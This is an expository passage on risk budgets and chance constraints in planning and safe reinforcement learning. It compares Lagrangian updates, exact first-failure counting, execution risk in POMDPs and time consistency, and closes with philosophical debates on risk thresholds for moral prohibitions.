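In all these examples, the planner knows the probabilities. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent instead learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. In safe reinforcement learning, unsafe behaviour also adds to a separate cost. The designer can fix the penalty λ on that cost before training, or set a limit on the cost and let the training program adjust λ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the adjustable λ a "learned price of constraint violation".

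The simplest rule raises λ when the agent's average cost C is above the limit d and lowers it when C is below. With η for a small step size,

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(C_k - d)\big).$$

This resembles the last step of chance-constrained dynamic programming, except that the program changes λ while the agent is still learning. As a result, λ and the agent's behavior can oscillate. If λ rises too slowly, the agent keeps breaking the limit. Because λ accumulates past violations, it can also stay high for some time after the agent has become safe. A second rule, called PID control, is meant to damp these oscillations by adjusting λ according to the current excess and how fast the cost is rising, as well as the accumulated total.

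*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compares both rules with fixed penalties on eight simulated tasks. Four are navigation tasks, and in the other four the agent controls a moving body at a safe speed. For each task, the researchers trained agents with 25 fixed penalties between 0.1 and 10. They measured how much cost and reward each penalty led to, so they could pick the best fixed penalty for a given limit in hindsight. They averaged their results over ten training runs of 35 million steps each.

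The limit applies to the average cost, not the probability of any failure, so it is weaker than a joint chance constraint. An agent with an average cost of 10 might have a cost of 100 in one run out of ten and none in the others. The next table gives the average cost near the end of training on the four navigation tasks, which had limits of 10 and 25.

| Task | Limit | Best fixed penalty | Simple rule | PID rule |
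|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 3.9 | 9.6 | 4.1 |
| Circle | 25 | 4.8 | 19.9 | 23.4 |
| Goal | 10 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 27.5 |
| Goal | 25 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 30.8 |
| Button | 10 | 11.4 | 7.8 | 15.6 |
| Button | 25 | 14.1 | 26.7 | 24.9 |
| Push | 10 | 11.9 | 8.9 | 10.7 |
| Push | 25 | 28.1 | 25.4 | 20.4 |

The fixed penalty met the limit in four of the eight cases, the simple rule in five and the PID rule in four. These counts don't show that any of the three is generally better. All the misses by the fixed penalty and the simple rule were smaller than one standard deviation across training runs. Three of the PID rule's four misses were larger than that. But Spoor and colleagues used the same PID settings on every task and switched off the part that reacts to how fast the cost is rising, so different settings might have done better.

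The agent's reward can also change a great deal with the limit. On the Goal task with a limit of 10, agents trained with the simple rule earned an average return (total reward) of 6.6. Those trained with the PID rule earned 22.3 but reached nearly three times the limit. With a limit of 25, all three methods earned between 22 and 25. A designer who chose 10 because it is a round number would therefore give up most of the return on this task. The choice of limit also affected the result in the Mars example, where the landing site differed between 1% and 0.1%.

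The practical reason to use a limit is that a good fixed penalty takes much more work to find. Searching over 25 penalties took 250 training runs per task, while each automatic rule needed ten runs for each limit. Spoor and colleagues also found that the best penalty depends strongly on the task, so a designer can't safely reuse one that worked on another task.

Fixed penalties have also proved too weak or too strong in other experiments. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that on CarButton, a simulated driving task, a version with a fixed λ either exceeded the cost limit or lost nearly all its reward. *MC-CPO* (2026) trained simulated tutoring systems that could earn rewards for keeping students engaged without teaching them much. In its larger experiments, raising the penalty a hundredfold, from 0.05 to 5, made no difference.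 The paper explains that exploiting the engagement reward can remain the best policy whenever that reward outweighs the penalty. An enormous penalty isn't a good solution either, because large penalties can make learning unstable and the agent too cautious, as *CSPO* points out.

Neither a penalty nor a limit guarantees safe behaviour during training. But a limit gives the designer a number to compare with the measured cost, which a penalty alone does not. The designer can see that the agent's cost is 27.5 when the limit is 10.

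## How much performance the division gives away

A planner that relies on Boole's inequality keeps the sum of the risks at the individual steps at or below Δ. The true probability of failure is often lower than this sum, so the plan is safer than the user asked for and usually takes a longer path or uses more fuel than necessary.

The size of the gap depends on how many steps fail in a run that goes wrong. If 0.1% of runs fail, at three steps each on average, the sum comes to 0.3%. In general, with F_k again for failure at step k,

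$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Pr(F_k) \;=\; \Pr(\text{any failure}) \times E[\text{number of failed steps} \mid \text{at least one}].$$

If no run can fail more than once, the last factor is 1 and the sum is exact.

A 1% bound divided equally among ten steps allows each step a 0.1% chance of failure. If each step uses its full share and failures are independent, the true total is 0.9955%, close to the bound because very few runs fail more than once. If all ten steps fail together or not at all, the true total is only 0.1%, and nine-tenths of the allowance goes unused.

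For independent failures, Ono and colleagues cite a proof that the unused part of the bound is on the order of Δ², so it shrinks much faster than the bound. With ten equal shares, the unused part is 0.0045 percentage points at a bound of 1%, 0.44 points at 10% and almost 10 points at 50%, though few users would accept a bound near 50%.

Unused allowance also widens the safety margin less than its size suggests. If the ten steps always fail together, each could have the full 1% as its share. With Gaussian errors, that would cut the margin from 3.09 to 2.33 standard deviations. Leaving nine-tenths of the allowance unused therefore widens the margin by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. If the failures are independent, an exact calculation would narrow the margin by only about a thousandth of a standard deviation.

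Using shorter time steps makes the gap larger. If a vehicle stays inside a no-go area for ten seconds, a planner that checks its position every ten seconds counts about one failure, while a planner that checks every second counts about ten. The true risk hardly changes, except that the more frequent checks catch a few short incursions that the other planner misses.

### The path-planning test

Ono and colleagues measured the gap on one of their maps with randomly placed obstacles. They computed a policy for each of three bounds and simulated each policy 10,000 times.

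| Risk bound | Risk computed with Boole's inequality | Failures in 10,000 simulated runs | Simulated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.70% | 805 | 8.05% |
| 1% | 0.95% | 81 | 0.81% |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 6 | 0.06% |

Boole's inequality accounts only for the gap between the computed risk and the simulated failure rate. The gap between the bound and the computed risk comes from the search for the shadow price λ, which stops at a finite tolerance and may find no policy that uses the whole bound. At the 10% bound, the search left 1.3 percentage points unused and Boole's inequality only 0.65. At the 1% bound, the search left 0.05 points unused and Boole's inequality about 0.14, though sampling error alone could easily shift the 0.14 by 0.1 points.

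The last row is not enough to confirm that the policy meets the 0.1% bound, because a true rate anywhere between about 0.02% and 0.13% could plausibly produce six failures. The inequality is the reason to believe the bound, provided that the model is right.

Dividing the computed risk by the simulated failure rate gives the average number of failed steps in a failing run, which is about 1.1 at the 10% bound and 1.2 at the 1% bound. These numbers are low partly because the method adds a penalty of λ for every failed step, so it strongly favors steering a vehicle that drifts into an obstacle back out at once. The test therefore supports Ono and colleagues' claim that the conservatism is moderate, but only for a system that can leave a failed state quickly.

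### Counting only the first failure

The double counting disappears if the planner counts only the first failure in each run. A run can't have its first failure at both step 3 and step 7, so these events never overlap and their probabilities add up exactly:

$$\Pr(\text{any failure}) \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{N}\Pr(\text{no failure before step } k, \text{ and failure at step } k).$$

For ten independent steps that each have a 0.1% chance of failure, the probability that a given step is the first to fail falls slowly from 0.1% at the first step to 0.0991% at the tenth. These probabilities sum to 0.9955%. If the ten steps always fail together, the probability is 0.1% for the first step and zero for the others.

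Computing the exact failure probability of a finished policy is no harder than bounding it with Boole's inequality. For the bound, the backward pass in chance-constrained dynamic programming adds the average risk of the next states to the risk of every state, including failed states. For the exact probability, the planner skips this addition for failed states, so their risk is 1. Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, give this calculation in terms of the probability of staying safe.

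Choosing the policy is harder, because the planner has to charge λ for the first failure only. When the vehicle is in an obstacle at step 7, its position doesn't reveal whether it was also in one at step 3. Schmid and colleagues solve this with the yes-or-no entry described earlier. The entry, b, starts at 1 and follows the rule

$$b_{k+1} = \begin{cases} b_k & \text{if } x_{k+1} \in X_{k+1},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

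Once b falls to 0, it stays there. At the end, b is 1 if the whole run was safe and 0 otherwise, so its average over all runs is the probability of staying safe throughout. The joint chance constraint therefore becomes a limit on the average of b at the last step. This final value can be included in the cost like any other final cost, so ordinary dynamic programming works again.

Wang and Gros developed an exact method that takes more computation. They found that a planner can add a penalty that depends on the whole mission's probability of safety, and still plan backwards step by step, if the penalty is a straight-line function of that probability. They suspect that this may be the only case. A cap is not a straight line, because it imposes no penalty on one side of the limit and forbids everything on the other. They therefore add an entry to the state, but theirs is an entire function instead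 of a yes or no. If such a function assigned one number to each cell of the 100-by-100 obstacle map, the planner would have to plan for every combination of 10,000 numbers. Wang and Gros acknowledge that the problem becomes much harder, and their case study has only one dimension.

The yes-or-no entry at most doubles the number of states, but Schmid and colleagues found their method slightly faster in practice than the one based on Boole's inequality. Once a run has failed, later decisions can't undo the failure, so the best policy minimises cost alone, whatever λ is. The planner computes that part once and, for each new value of λ, recalculates only for runs that are still safe.

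### What exact counting gains

Schmid and colleagues compared the exact method with the one based on Boole's inequality on a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed, so the policy controls only its direction. At each of 20 steps, the vehicle incurs a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the centre of the map. They first tuned both policies to stay safe with a true probability of 90%. The average penalty was 7,260 with the exact method and 7,580 with Boole's inequality, about 4% higher.

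They attribute this difference to what the vehicle does after a failure. Under Boole's inequality, every further step in the restricted area adds another penalty of λ, so the vehicle leaves as fast as possible. With exact counting, further steps add no penalty, so the vehicle carries on through the area. Some users would prefer the policy with the higher cost. If each extra minute in the area does more damage, the expected number of failed steps, which is what Boole's inequality counts, measures harm better than the probability of any failure.

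In a second test, the unsafe area lay at the centre of the map, where costs are lowest, and the gap between the methods was much larger than in the first test. With a required safety of 60%, the exact method's policy had a cost of 4,122, compared with 5,822 for the method of Ono and colleagues. With a required safety of 10%, the costs were 1,522 and 4,113. Part of the gap at 10% comes from misjudging the safety of finished policies. When the researchers kept the penalty on every failed step but calculated each policy's safety exactly, the cost fell from 4,113 to 3,330.

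A safety of 10% means a 90% chance of failure, so these figures are a poor guide to a mission that allows at most a 1% chance. Schmid and colleagues show that the gap closes as the required safety approaches 100%, as long as 100% safety is achievable.

Adding up the risks at each step can overstate a plan's total probability of failure, and raising the penalty for failure doesn't always correct the resulting choice of plan. Suppose one plan has a 10% chance of failing at the first of three steps, and stays in failure until the end if it does. Another has a 20% chance of failing, at the last step only. The first plan is safer, but its step risks add up to 30%, while the second plan's add up to 20%. A planner that charges a penalty λ for every failed step ranks the second plan higher however large λ is. If the planner limits the summed risk to 15%, it reports that no acceptable plan exists,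 although the first plan's total probability of failure is only 10%.

A single penalty for failure avoids the performance loss that comes from dividing the allowed probability of failure among decisions. *Bi-directional Value Learning for Risk-aware Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) proves that, in the planning problems it considers, the policy with the lowest expected cost also has the lowest risk when the penalty for ending in failure grows without limit.

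The fishery test of Schmid and colleagues shows the same problem in a more realistic setting. The planner must maximize the catch over 100 steps while keeping the stock at 13 units or more throughout with probability 75%. Below 13 units the stock almost never recovers, even if fishing stops, so a collapse at step 20 counts as about 80 failures. If every collapse came that early, a limit of 25% on the expected number of failed steps would allow a collapse in only about 0.3% of runs. The problem has no acceptable solution under Boole's inequality.

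To get a comparison anyway, the researchers again kept the penalty on every failed step but measured safety exactly. The resulting policy caught 121.69 units, while the exact policy caught 130.13, about 7% more. Neither policy is a good way to run a fishery. The exact policy fishes hard early and, if the stock collapses, takes whatever remains. The penalty policy avoids a collapse until near the end, when few penalties can still accumulate, and then causes one. Schmid and colleagues say their formulation suits systems that restart from the same state many times and for which a constraint no longer matters once broken, but a fish stock meets neither condition.

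Exact counting also requires a grid of states. The vehicle's map had 2,500 cells and eight directions. A spacecraft has three coordinates of position and three of velocity, and dividing each into 50 intervals would make 15.6 billion cells. The convex planners described earlier, such as p-Sulu, don't need a grid. Schmid and colleagues concede that such methods are computationally superior, though they require special kinds of dynamics, noise and safe regions. For a system with many dimensions, the main disadvantage of exact counting is that it rules out those planners.

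### Execution risk when the state is partly hidden

The methods so far assume that the system always knows its state. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), it has only unreliable or incomplete readings, so it keeps a *belief*, a list of the possible states with a probability for each. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) extended chance constraints to such problems using *execution risk*, the probability that a policy leads to failure at some point from the present belief onwards. Their search algorithm, RAO*, keeps this risk within a bound.

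Execution risk rests on the same idea of counting only first failures. Write b for the present belief, now in place of the yes-or-no entry, and a for the action that the policy takes there. Let r(b, a) be the probability that this action causes a failure, and b_o the updated belief after a safe action and a reading o. Then

$$\mathrm{er}(b) \;=\; r(b,a) \;+\; \big(1-r(b,a)\big)\sum_{o} \Pr(o \mid b, a, \text{safe})\; \mathrm{er}(b_o),$$

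and the execution risk is zero once no actions remain. The second term includes only runs that survived the action, so a run that has already failed never adds to the total again.

For example, a rover has two drives ahead and believes that the ground is firm with probability 80% and soft with probability 20%. Each drive fails 1% of the time on firm ground and 5% of the time on soft ground. The first drive therefore has a risk of 1.8%. If the rover survives it, soft ground becomes slightly less likely, at 19.35%, because rovers on soft ground fail more often. A sensor then shows which type of ground it is. If the rover drives on regardless, the execution risk is

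$$1.8\% + 98.2\% \times (80.65\% \times 1\% + 19.35\% \times 5\%) \approx 3.54\%.$$

If it drives on when the ground is firm and stops otherwise, the risk is 2.59%. A 3% cap rules out the first policy and allows the second.

RAO* builds a tree of possible actions and readings from the current belief. For each unexplored branch, it uses an estimate that never exceeds the actual remaining risk. If the risk counted so far plus this estimate exceeds the cap, every policy that follows the branch must break the cap, so RAO* drops the branch. In the rover example, it would immediately drop a first drive over rocks with a 4% risk, without examining what comes after it. This saves a lot of work in longer problems, because with five actions and three readings at each step, ten further steps have more than 500 billion possible continuations.

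A branch that survives this test may still be too risky, because the estimate is optimistic. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) raises this objection to earlier pruning methods, which have to check the remaining actions again, and proposes a pruning rule that needs no second check. An unfinished RAO* policy may also be riskier than it looks, because part of its risk is still an optimistic estimate. By contrast, every intermediate plan that Iterative Risk Allocation produces satisfies the bound. RAO* also considers only deterministic policies, although Chatterjee and colleagues point out that randomised ones are more powerful.

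Santana and colleagues demonstrated RAO* on restoring the power supply in an electricity network after a fault, and on autonomous agents that do scientific work. *Hybrid Risk-Aware Conditional Planning with Applications in Autonomous Vehicles*, by Huang, Jasour and colleagues, later applied a chance-constrained POMDP to driving, where the planner controls one vehicle and each of the others may choose among several manoeuvres. These applications show that execution risk is useful beyond small textbook problems, but the search can still become very large because the number of possible beliefs grows with every reading.

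Later methods sample the tree instead of searching it systematically. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2024) uses Monte Carlo tree search, which spends most of its samples on promising branches. A user can stop the method at any time.

*Vulcan* (2018) uses a similar search for large problems in which the system does know its state, and lets the permitted risk depend on the reward. Runs that fail early have a high risk and almost no reward to justify it, so the method assigns them a risk of zero and raises the figure for safe runs to compensate. If the only risk is a 20% chance of failure at the first step, each safe run is assigned a risk of 25%, and the average over all runs is still 20%.

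### Other ways to reduce the loss

A planner that has no grid and no search tree can correct Boole's sum by subtracting overlaps. The simplest safe correction uses neighbouring steps:

$$\Pr(\text{any failure}) \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{N}\Pr(F_k) \;-\; \sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\Pr(F_k \text{ and } F_{k+1}).$$

This holds because a run that fails at m steps contains at most m − 1 neighbouring pairs of failures, so at least one failure is left after the subtraction. For ten steps at 0.1% that always fail together, the result is 1% − 0.9% = 0.1%, which is exact. Subtracting *all* 45 pairs would give −3.5%. The full inclusion-exclusion formula adds back the triples, subtracts the sets of four and so on, and has 2^N − 1 terms for N steps. Even with the simple correction, the risk at one step depends on its neighbours, so the planner can no longer give each step an independent limit.

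If all errors are Gaussian, a planner can instead draw one region around the whole planned path that contains the actual path with probability 1 − Δ, and keep that region clear of obstacles. This is usually worse than Boole's inequality. For ten independent errors and a 1% bound, a spherical region needs a radius of 4.82 standard deviations, while equal shares of the bound give a margin of 3.09. With 100 errors, the figures are about 11.7 and 3.7. Ono and colleagues report that Boole's inequality is substantially less conservative than several other approximations.

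Sampling accounts for any dependence between steps, because the engineer counts the simulated runs that contain a failure. It can also recover much of the performance lost by using Boole's inequality. If a plan made for a nominal bound of 1% fails in only 0.3% of simulated runs, the engineer can raise the nominal bound and plan again until the simulated rate is close to 1%. The guarantee then comes from the simulation instead of the inequality, and estimating very small probabilities takes many runs.

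### When the simple division is good enough

The shadow price gives a quick estimate of how much exact counting could improve a plan. In the Mars landing study, λ was 725 metres at the 1% bound, and the plan's computed risk was 0.99%. If exact counting had allowed plans whose risks sum to 2%, twice the bound, the expected drive could have shortened by at most 725 × 1.01%, or 7.3 metres, which is just over 1% of the total of about 638 metres.

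The estimate is less reassuring when λ is large, which can happen when a slightly looser bound would allow a much better route. In p-Sulu's room-crossing problem, the detour had about three times the objective value of the narrow passage. If conservatism alone ruled out the passage, the vehicle would have to take the detour, roughly tripling the objective value.

Equal or optimised shares are good enough when the bound is a few per cent or less and a failing run usually fails only once or twice. An engineer can check the second condition by simulating the plan and counting the failures in each failing run. If failures persist, as in the fishery, a planner that already uses a grid should add the yes-or-no entry, which adds almost no computation.

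Boole's inequality is exact if the model ends the run when a rover drives into a crater, because each run can then fail only once. If the model instead keeps the rover in the crater for the remaining 49 steps, the planner counts that one crash as 50 failures.

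## Whether a risk budget stays sensible as the sequence unfolds

The calculations so far all take place before the first step. Most real systems replan as they go, and each new plan needs a risk bound. If every plan gets the full original bound, that bound no longer limits the risk of the whole sequence. A system that takes a 1% risk in each of 100 independent episodes has a 63% chance of failing at least once.

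This mistake is easy to make because the terminology is ambiguous. Wang and Gros point out that some engineers use "joint chance constraint" for a limit on risk over the whole mission, while others use it for a limit on risk over the steps that a controller looks ahead, which are usually far fewer. If the ten-step controller of Marques Barbosa and Löfberg spread its renewable 15% risk budget evenly, it would take a risk of about 1.5% at every step it carried out, and over 100 steps the total probability of failure would be about 78%. In 2022 Wang and Gros knew of only a tentative scheme for making such controllers keep to a limit on risk over the whole mission.

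A fresh 1% risk allowance for each of the 100 episodes is reasonable if the episodes are flights with different passengers who each accepted a 1% risk, but it is an error if one person is aboard all 100 flights and agreed to 1% in total.

### What remains after a safe stretch

Suppose a system has come safely through a stretch in which it had a probability r of failing. Write q for the probability that it fails later, given that it has survived so far. Seen from the start, the total probability of failure is r + (1 − r)q. Keeping this at or below Δ requires

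$$q \;\le\; \frac{\Delta - r}{1 - r}.$$

With a bound of 1% and a risk of 0.4% already taken, the risk allowed for the rest of the sequence, if no failure has occurred, is 0.6% divided by 99.6%, or 0.602%. This is slightly more than 0.6% because it applies only to the 99.6% of runs that have not yet failed. A planner that started again with the full 1% would bring the total risk of failure to about 1.4%.

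If a rover with a 1% risk budget takes a 0.9% risk and survives, it has about 0.1% left. The 0.9% still counts against the budget, even if the rover's operators feel it shouldn't, because the bound also covers the runs in which the gamble failed.

### A budget for a system that adapts

The formula requires r, which is hard to calculate when each choice depends on what has happened so far. A running budget avoids that calculation. Before each action, the system computes an upper bound on the probability that the action causes a failure, given everything that has happened so far. If adding this bound to the running total would take the total above Δ, the system does not act. The probability of any failure is then at most Δ, however the system chooses its actions, even if it bases them on how much of the budget is left.

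To prove this, write H_k for the history up to and including the choice of action k, c_k for the charge, and F_k for the event that action k causes a failure. If the system has stopped, c_k is zero. The charging rule says that Pr(F_k | H_k) ≤ c_k. Averaging over all possible histories gives Pr(F_k) ≤ E[c_k]. With Boole's inequality,

$$\Pr(\text{any failure}) \;\le\; \sum_k \Pr(F_k) \;\le\; \sum_k E[c_k] \;=\; E\Big[\sum_k c_k\Big] \;\le\; \Delta.$$

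The last inequality holds because the charges sum to at most Δ in every run, so the average of that sum is also at most Δ. The proof doesn't assume that failures are independent or that the number of actions is fixed in advance.

Subtracting each charge from the budget is slightly too cautious, and the system can use the remainder formula after each safe action instead. Suppose it has a budget b and takes an action with charge c and true risk p, where p is at most c. If the later actions keep to their budget of (b − c)/(1 − c), the total risk is at most p + (1 − p)(b − c)/(1 − c). This bound is largest when p equals c, where it equals b. By induction backwards from the last action, the total risk stays within the budget for any finite sequence. With a budget of 50% and charges of 5%, subtraction permits 10 actions and the formula permits 13. With a budget of 1% and charges of 0.1%, both permit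 10.

Both versions depend on the words "given everything that has happened so far". Suppose a delivery vehicle fails on 1% of drives on icy roads and never on dry ones, and one day in ten is icy. The average risk is 0.1%, so an engineer who counts the average for each drive will allow ten drives on a 1% budget. If customers order deliveries mainly when it is icy, all ten drives may fall on icy days, and the total probability of failure is then 9.6%. The engineer should instead count 1% for a drive on an icy day and nothing for a drive on a dry one. More generally, the risk counted for each action has to reflect whatever information the system uses to choose its actions.

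The guarantee also assumes that stopping is safe, which is true for a rover that can park but not for an aircraft in flight. If landing from any point on the route carries a risk of up to 0.2%, the planner must reserve 0.2% of the risk budget for landing and reject any action that would leave less.

### Plans that look acceptable only at the start

A running budget limits the charges in every run. Ono and colleagues use a looser constraint that limits the probability of failure given the starting state, so a plan may take more risk on some branches if it takes less on others.

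For example, suppose a rover's total probability of failure is capped at 1%. Half the time the air is clear and driving is safe. Otherwise there is dust, and the rover can either drive with a 2% risk of failure or wait and incur a penalty of 10. Driving in both cases incurs no penalty and has a total risk of 1%, so it meets the cap. But if there is dust, the risk from that point on is 2%. A planner that applies the 1% cap to the rest of the mission then has to wait, even though the original 1% total already included the chance of dust.

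This is a failure of *time consistency*, the property that a plan judged best at the start is still judged best when its later steps arrive. The operators could have seen the 2% before the rover set off, because the method of Ono and colleagues calculates the remaining risk for every state. But the method caps only the risk from the starting state.

The operators can keep to the original plan and drive into the dust. Over many missions, 1% of rovers will then fail, as planned. They can also apply the cap afresh and wait, which removes the risk but raises the average cost to 5. Mixing the two policies can exceed the 1% cap. If the operators follow the plan in dust, but in clear air notice an unused 1% and use it for a shortcut, the total risk is half of 2% plus half of 1%, or 1.5%.

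The right policy depends on whom the cap is meant to protect. An agency that runs many missions cares about the average over branches, so the original plan serves it well. Passengers who are already in the dust do not benefit from the chance that the air might have been clear. The pilot in the dispute over the value of information raises this same objection to flying into a known storm.

The same example shows why a planner working backwards can't judge a cap on the whole mission one branch at a time. The chances of staying safe are 100% in clear air and 98% in dust. Their average, 99%, meets the cap, but the dusty branch alone would break it.

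Wang and Gros supply the missing information by adding a function to the state. For every position the system could be in, the function gives the probability, calculated at the start, of arriving there without an earlier failure. It therefore covers positions the system did not reach. This information is needed to justify a 2% risk for a rover in the dust, because the case for it depends entirely on the safety of the clear branch.

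Moshe Haviv described the same problem in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996). He showed that when a constraint limits expected long-run frequencies, the only optimal policy can violate Bellman's principle of optimality, which says that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state the system has reached. This can happen when chance sends the system into one of several regions that it never leaves, because good behaviour in one region then offsets bad behaviour in another. His remedy was to impose the limit on every individual run. A running budget also limits every run, but it limits charges instead of frequencies.

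A fixed penalty is time consistent. If losing the rover counts as 300, driving into the dust has an expected penalty of 6, which is less than the penalty for waiting, and this comparison is the same before and after the dust arrives. Chance-constrained dynamic programming is also time consistent as long as the operators keep the shadow price λ they found at the start. If they search for λ again once the rover is in the dust, with a cap of 1% from there, λ has to rise above 500 before the rover will wait.

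### Nested risk measures

CVaR has the same weakness. If losing the rover is a loss of 100 and every other outcome is a loss of 0, the 95% CVaR of the original plan is 20 at the start and 40 once the dust arrives. With a limit of 30, the plan is acceptable at first but not after the dust arrives.

A *nested* risk measure avoids this by working backwards. The planner first calculates the CVaR at each later state, then treats those results as losses and takes their CVaR. In the example, the later values are 40 in dust and 0 in clear air. The worst 5% of cases are all dusty, so the nested value at the start is also 40. A limit of 30 rules the plan out at the start, so the planner doesn't set off and then have to abandon it.

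The drawback of the nested calculation is that caution compounds with each step. Suppose losing the rover counts as a loss of 100 and happens only if two independent accidents occur in a row, each with probability 5%. The chance of losing it is 0.25%, and the ordinary 95% CVaR is 5. In the nested calculation, the CVaR after the first accident is 100. Because that accident makes up the worst 5% of outcomes, the value at the start is also 100, the same as for a certain loss. This makes the nested version hard to interpret, as Majumdar and Pavone conceded when they recommended it. With more steps, it can assign an extremely unlikely chain of accidents the same risk as a certain loss.

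### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

A planner can also keep track of the remaining budget alongside the vehicle's position. The state becomes a pair (x, b), where b is what is left, and the planner finds the best action for each pair:

$$J_k(x,b) = \min_{u:\; c_k(x,u)\le b} \big\{\, g_k(x,u) + E[\,J_{k+1}(x_{k+1},\; b - c_k(x,u))\,] \,\big\}.$$

Here c_k(x, u) is the charge for action u. The rest of the plan is now always the best one for the vehicle's actual situation and budget, so the plan is time consistent. The main drawback is computing time. With a hundred possible budget levels, the map of 10,000 cells would require a million states.

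The rover reaches the dust with a 1% budget and has to wait, so this planner gives up the more efficient original plan. The planner can recover that plan by assigning different budgets to different branches, provided that their average stays within the remaining budget. A budget of zero in clear air and 2% in dust reproduces the original plan exactly. This allocation is also time consistent, because the 2% budget for dust is set in advance. But every possible next state needs its own budget, and the operators must still be willing to accept the assigned risk when the rover reaches that state.

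Some methods in safe reinforcement learning do something similar by giving the agent its remaining cost allowance as an extra input, so it can learn to take more risk when plenty is left and less when the allowance is nearly gone. This allowance usually shrinks only when a cost occurs, for example when the vehicle spends a second in a hazardous area. A risk budget has to shrink whenever the system takes a risk, even if nothing goes wrong, because an allowance that tracked only actual costs would not shrink until after a catastrophic failure.

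### Leftover risk near the end

A capped planner gains nothing from risk left unused after the last step, so near the end it will use what remains for very small gains. Suppose a rover has 0.7% left for its final drive, and a shortcut with a 0.6% risk would save one metre. The planner takes the shortcut, which implies that losing the rover is only as bad as driving about 167 extra metres. Earlier in the mission, the same planner may have been keeping a reserve for rough ground that the rover never met, and so refused a 0.5% risk that would have saved 40 metres. That refusal implies that losing the rover is as bad as driving more than 8,000 extra metres.

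Both decisions can be optimal under the cap, but an operator would probably be appalled by the last one. A penalty on risk that applies even below the cap, like the one in Marques Barbosa and Löfberg's controller, prevents that decision. If the planner must save at least 2,000 metres per expected rover loss, it can take a 0.6% risk only if doing so saves at least 12 metres. The cap still limits the total, and the leftover risk goes unused.

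Systems with no planned end have the opposite problem. To keep the total probability of failure below 1% for all time, the risk allowed each year has to shrink fast enough that the sum stays within that bound. If the system uses half of what remains each year, its allowance in the tenth year is about 0.001%, and soon it can hardly act. An annual bound of 1% avoids this by renewing the allowance each year, but over 50 years it permits a 39% chance of failure.

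### Which actions share one budget

Someone has to decide which actions a running budget covers. Moral philosophers have debated a very similar question about absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on killing innocent people whatever good it would do. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, explains why such a ban is hard to apply under uncertainty. If any chance of killing an innocent person is enough to forbid an action, the ban forbids almost every action, but if only certainty is enough, it almost never applies. The remaining option is a threshold probability between these extremes, below which good consequences can justify the risk.

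Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued that thresholds fail too. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, restates their example. Two skiers on separate paths are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier. The moral theory tells you to kill deliberate attackers and forbids you to kill anyone who is endangering others by accident, and you don't know which these skiers are. Suppose the threshold is a 10% chance of innocence, and each skier has an independent 9% chance of being innocent. Then you should shoot one skier, and you should shoot the other, but you must not shoot both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 17.2%. Shooting both with a single bullet would be over the threshold, even though two separate shots would each be under it.

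Engineers know this as the gap between individual and joint chance constraints. It is a problem for the moral theory because the two shootings are unrelated. Huemer proposes the principle that if A is right whether or not you do B, and B is right whether or not you do A, then doing both is right. (The "whether or not" condition excludes cases like a bomb that you can defuse by cutting either of two wires but that explodes if you cut both.) Under a running budget, the two shootings don't meet this condition, because shooting one skier uses up 9 of the 10 percentage points and shooting the other is then no longer right.

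Huemer objects that this reply fails over long sequences. Suppose the threshold is 1% and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that, or one in 100,000, which is a far stricter standard than any real court applies. If every case were exactly at that limit, 1,000 convictions would use up the budget, and about ten innocent people would be punished in a million convictions.

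Giving each person a separate budget is no better. If the threshold is 5%, jurors who once convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need to be 99% certain of guilt to convict again, while new jurors would need to be only 95% certain. Tarsney makes the same complaint about a lifetime "moral risk budget", under which one person may take a risk that a second person may not, simply because the second person has used more of her budget.

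These objections are strong against a fixed threshold that has to cover an ever longer sequence, but much weaker against a bound chosen for a sequence of known length, such as one rover's mission. A legislature that expects a million trials would set an acceptable rate of wrongful convictions rather than a 1% limit on the probability of ever having one. But it would then knowingly accept that some innocent people will be punished, which an absolute ban was supposed to rule out.

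Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply to Jackson and Smith that a threshold is defensible if the ban rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier faces a 9% chance of being wrongly killed whether or not you also shoot the other, so neither has a new objection when you shoot both. This also resolves the difficulty with the courts, because each defendant bears the risk of one trial, not a million.

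Limiting each person's risk has odd results in other cases. Huemer tests a 10% limit on a soldier who can end a just war in any of three ways. Shooting the enemy leader's brother has a 10.1% chance of killing one innocent person. Bombing a building has a 10% chance of killing 500. Destroying one of ten cities at random is certain to kill a million. The limit forbids only the first, because nobody endangered by the other two faces a risk above 10%. The expected numbers of innocent deaths are 0.101, 50 and a million, so a limit on each person's risk clearly needs to be combined with some account of the total expected harm. Huemer also notes that risks to the same person still add up, so two acts that each endanger the same skier bring back the original problem.

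Tarsney's own solution is to judge each choice separately, so that there is no total risk to limit. On this type of theory, you may not tell a lie now even to prevent yourself from telling five equally bad lies later. Shooting both skiers with a single bullet is permissible because it carries out two choices at once, and each is permissible on its own. But if you could only shoot both or neither, there would be one choice with a 17.2% risk, and the theory would forbid it. Tarsney admits that this result is "extremely counterintuitive", since firing the same bullet would be permissible if you could also aim at one skier alone.

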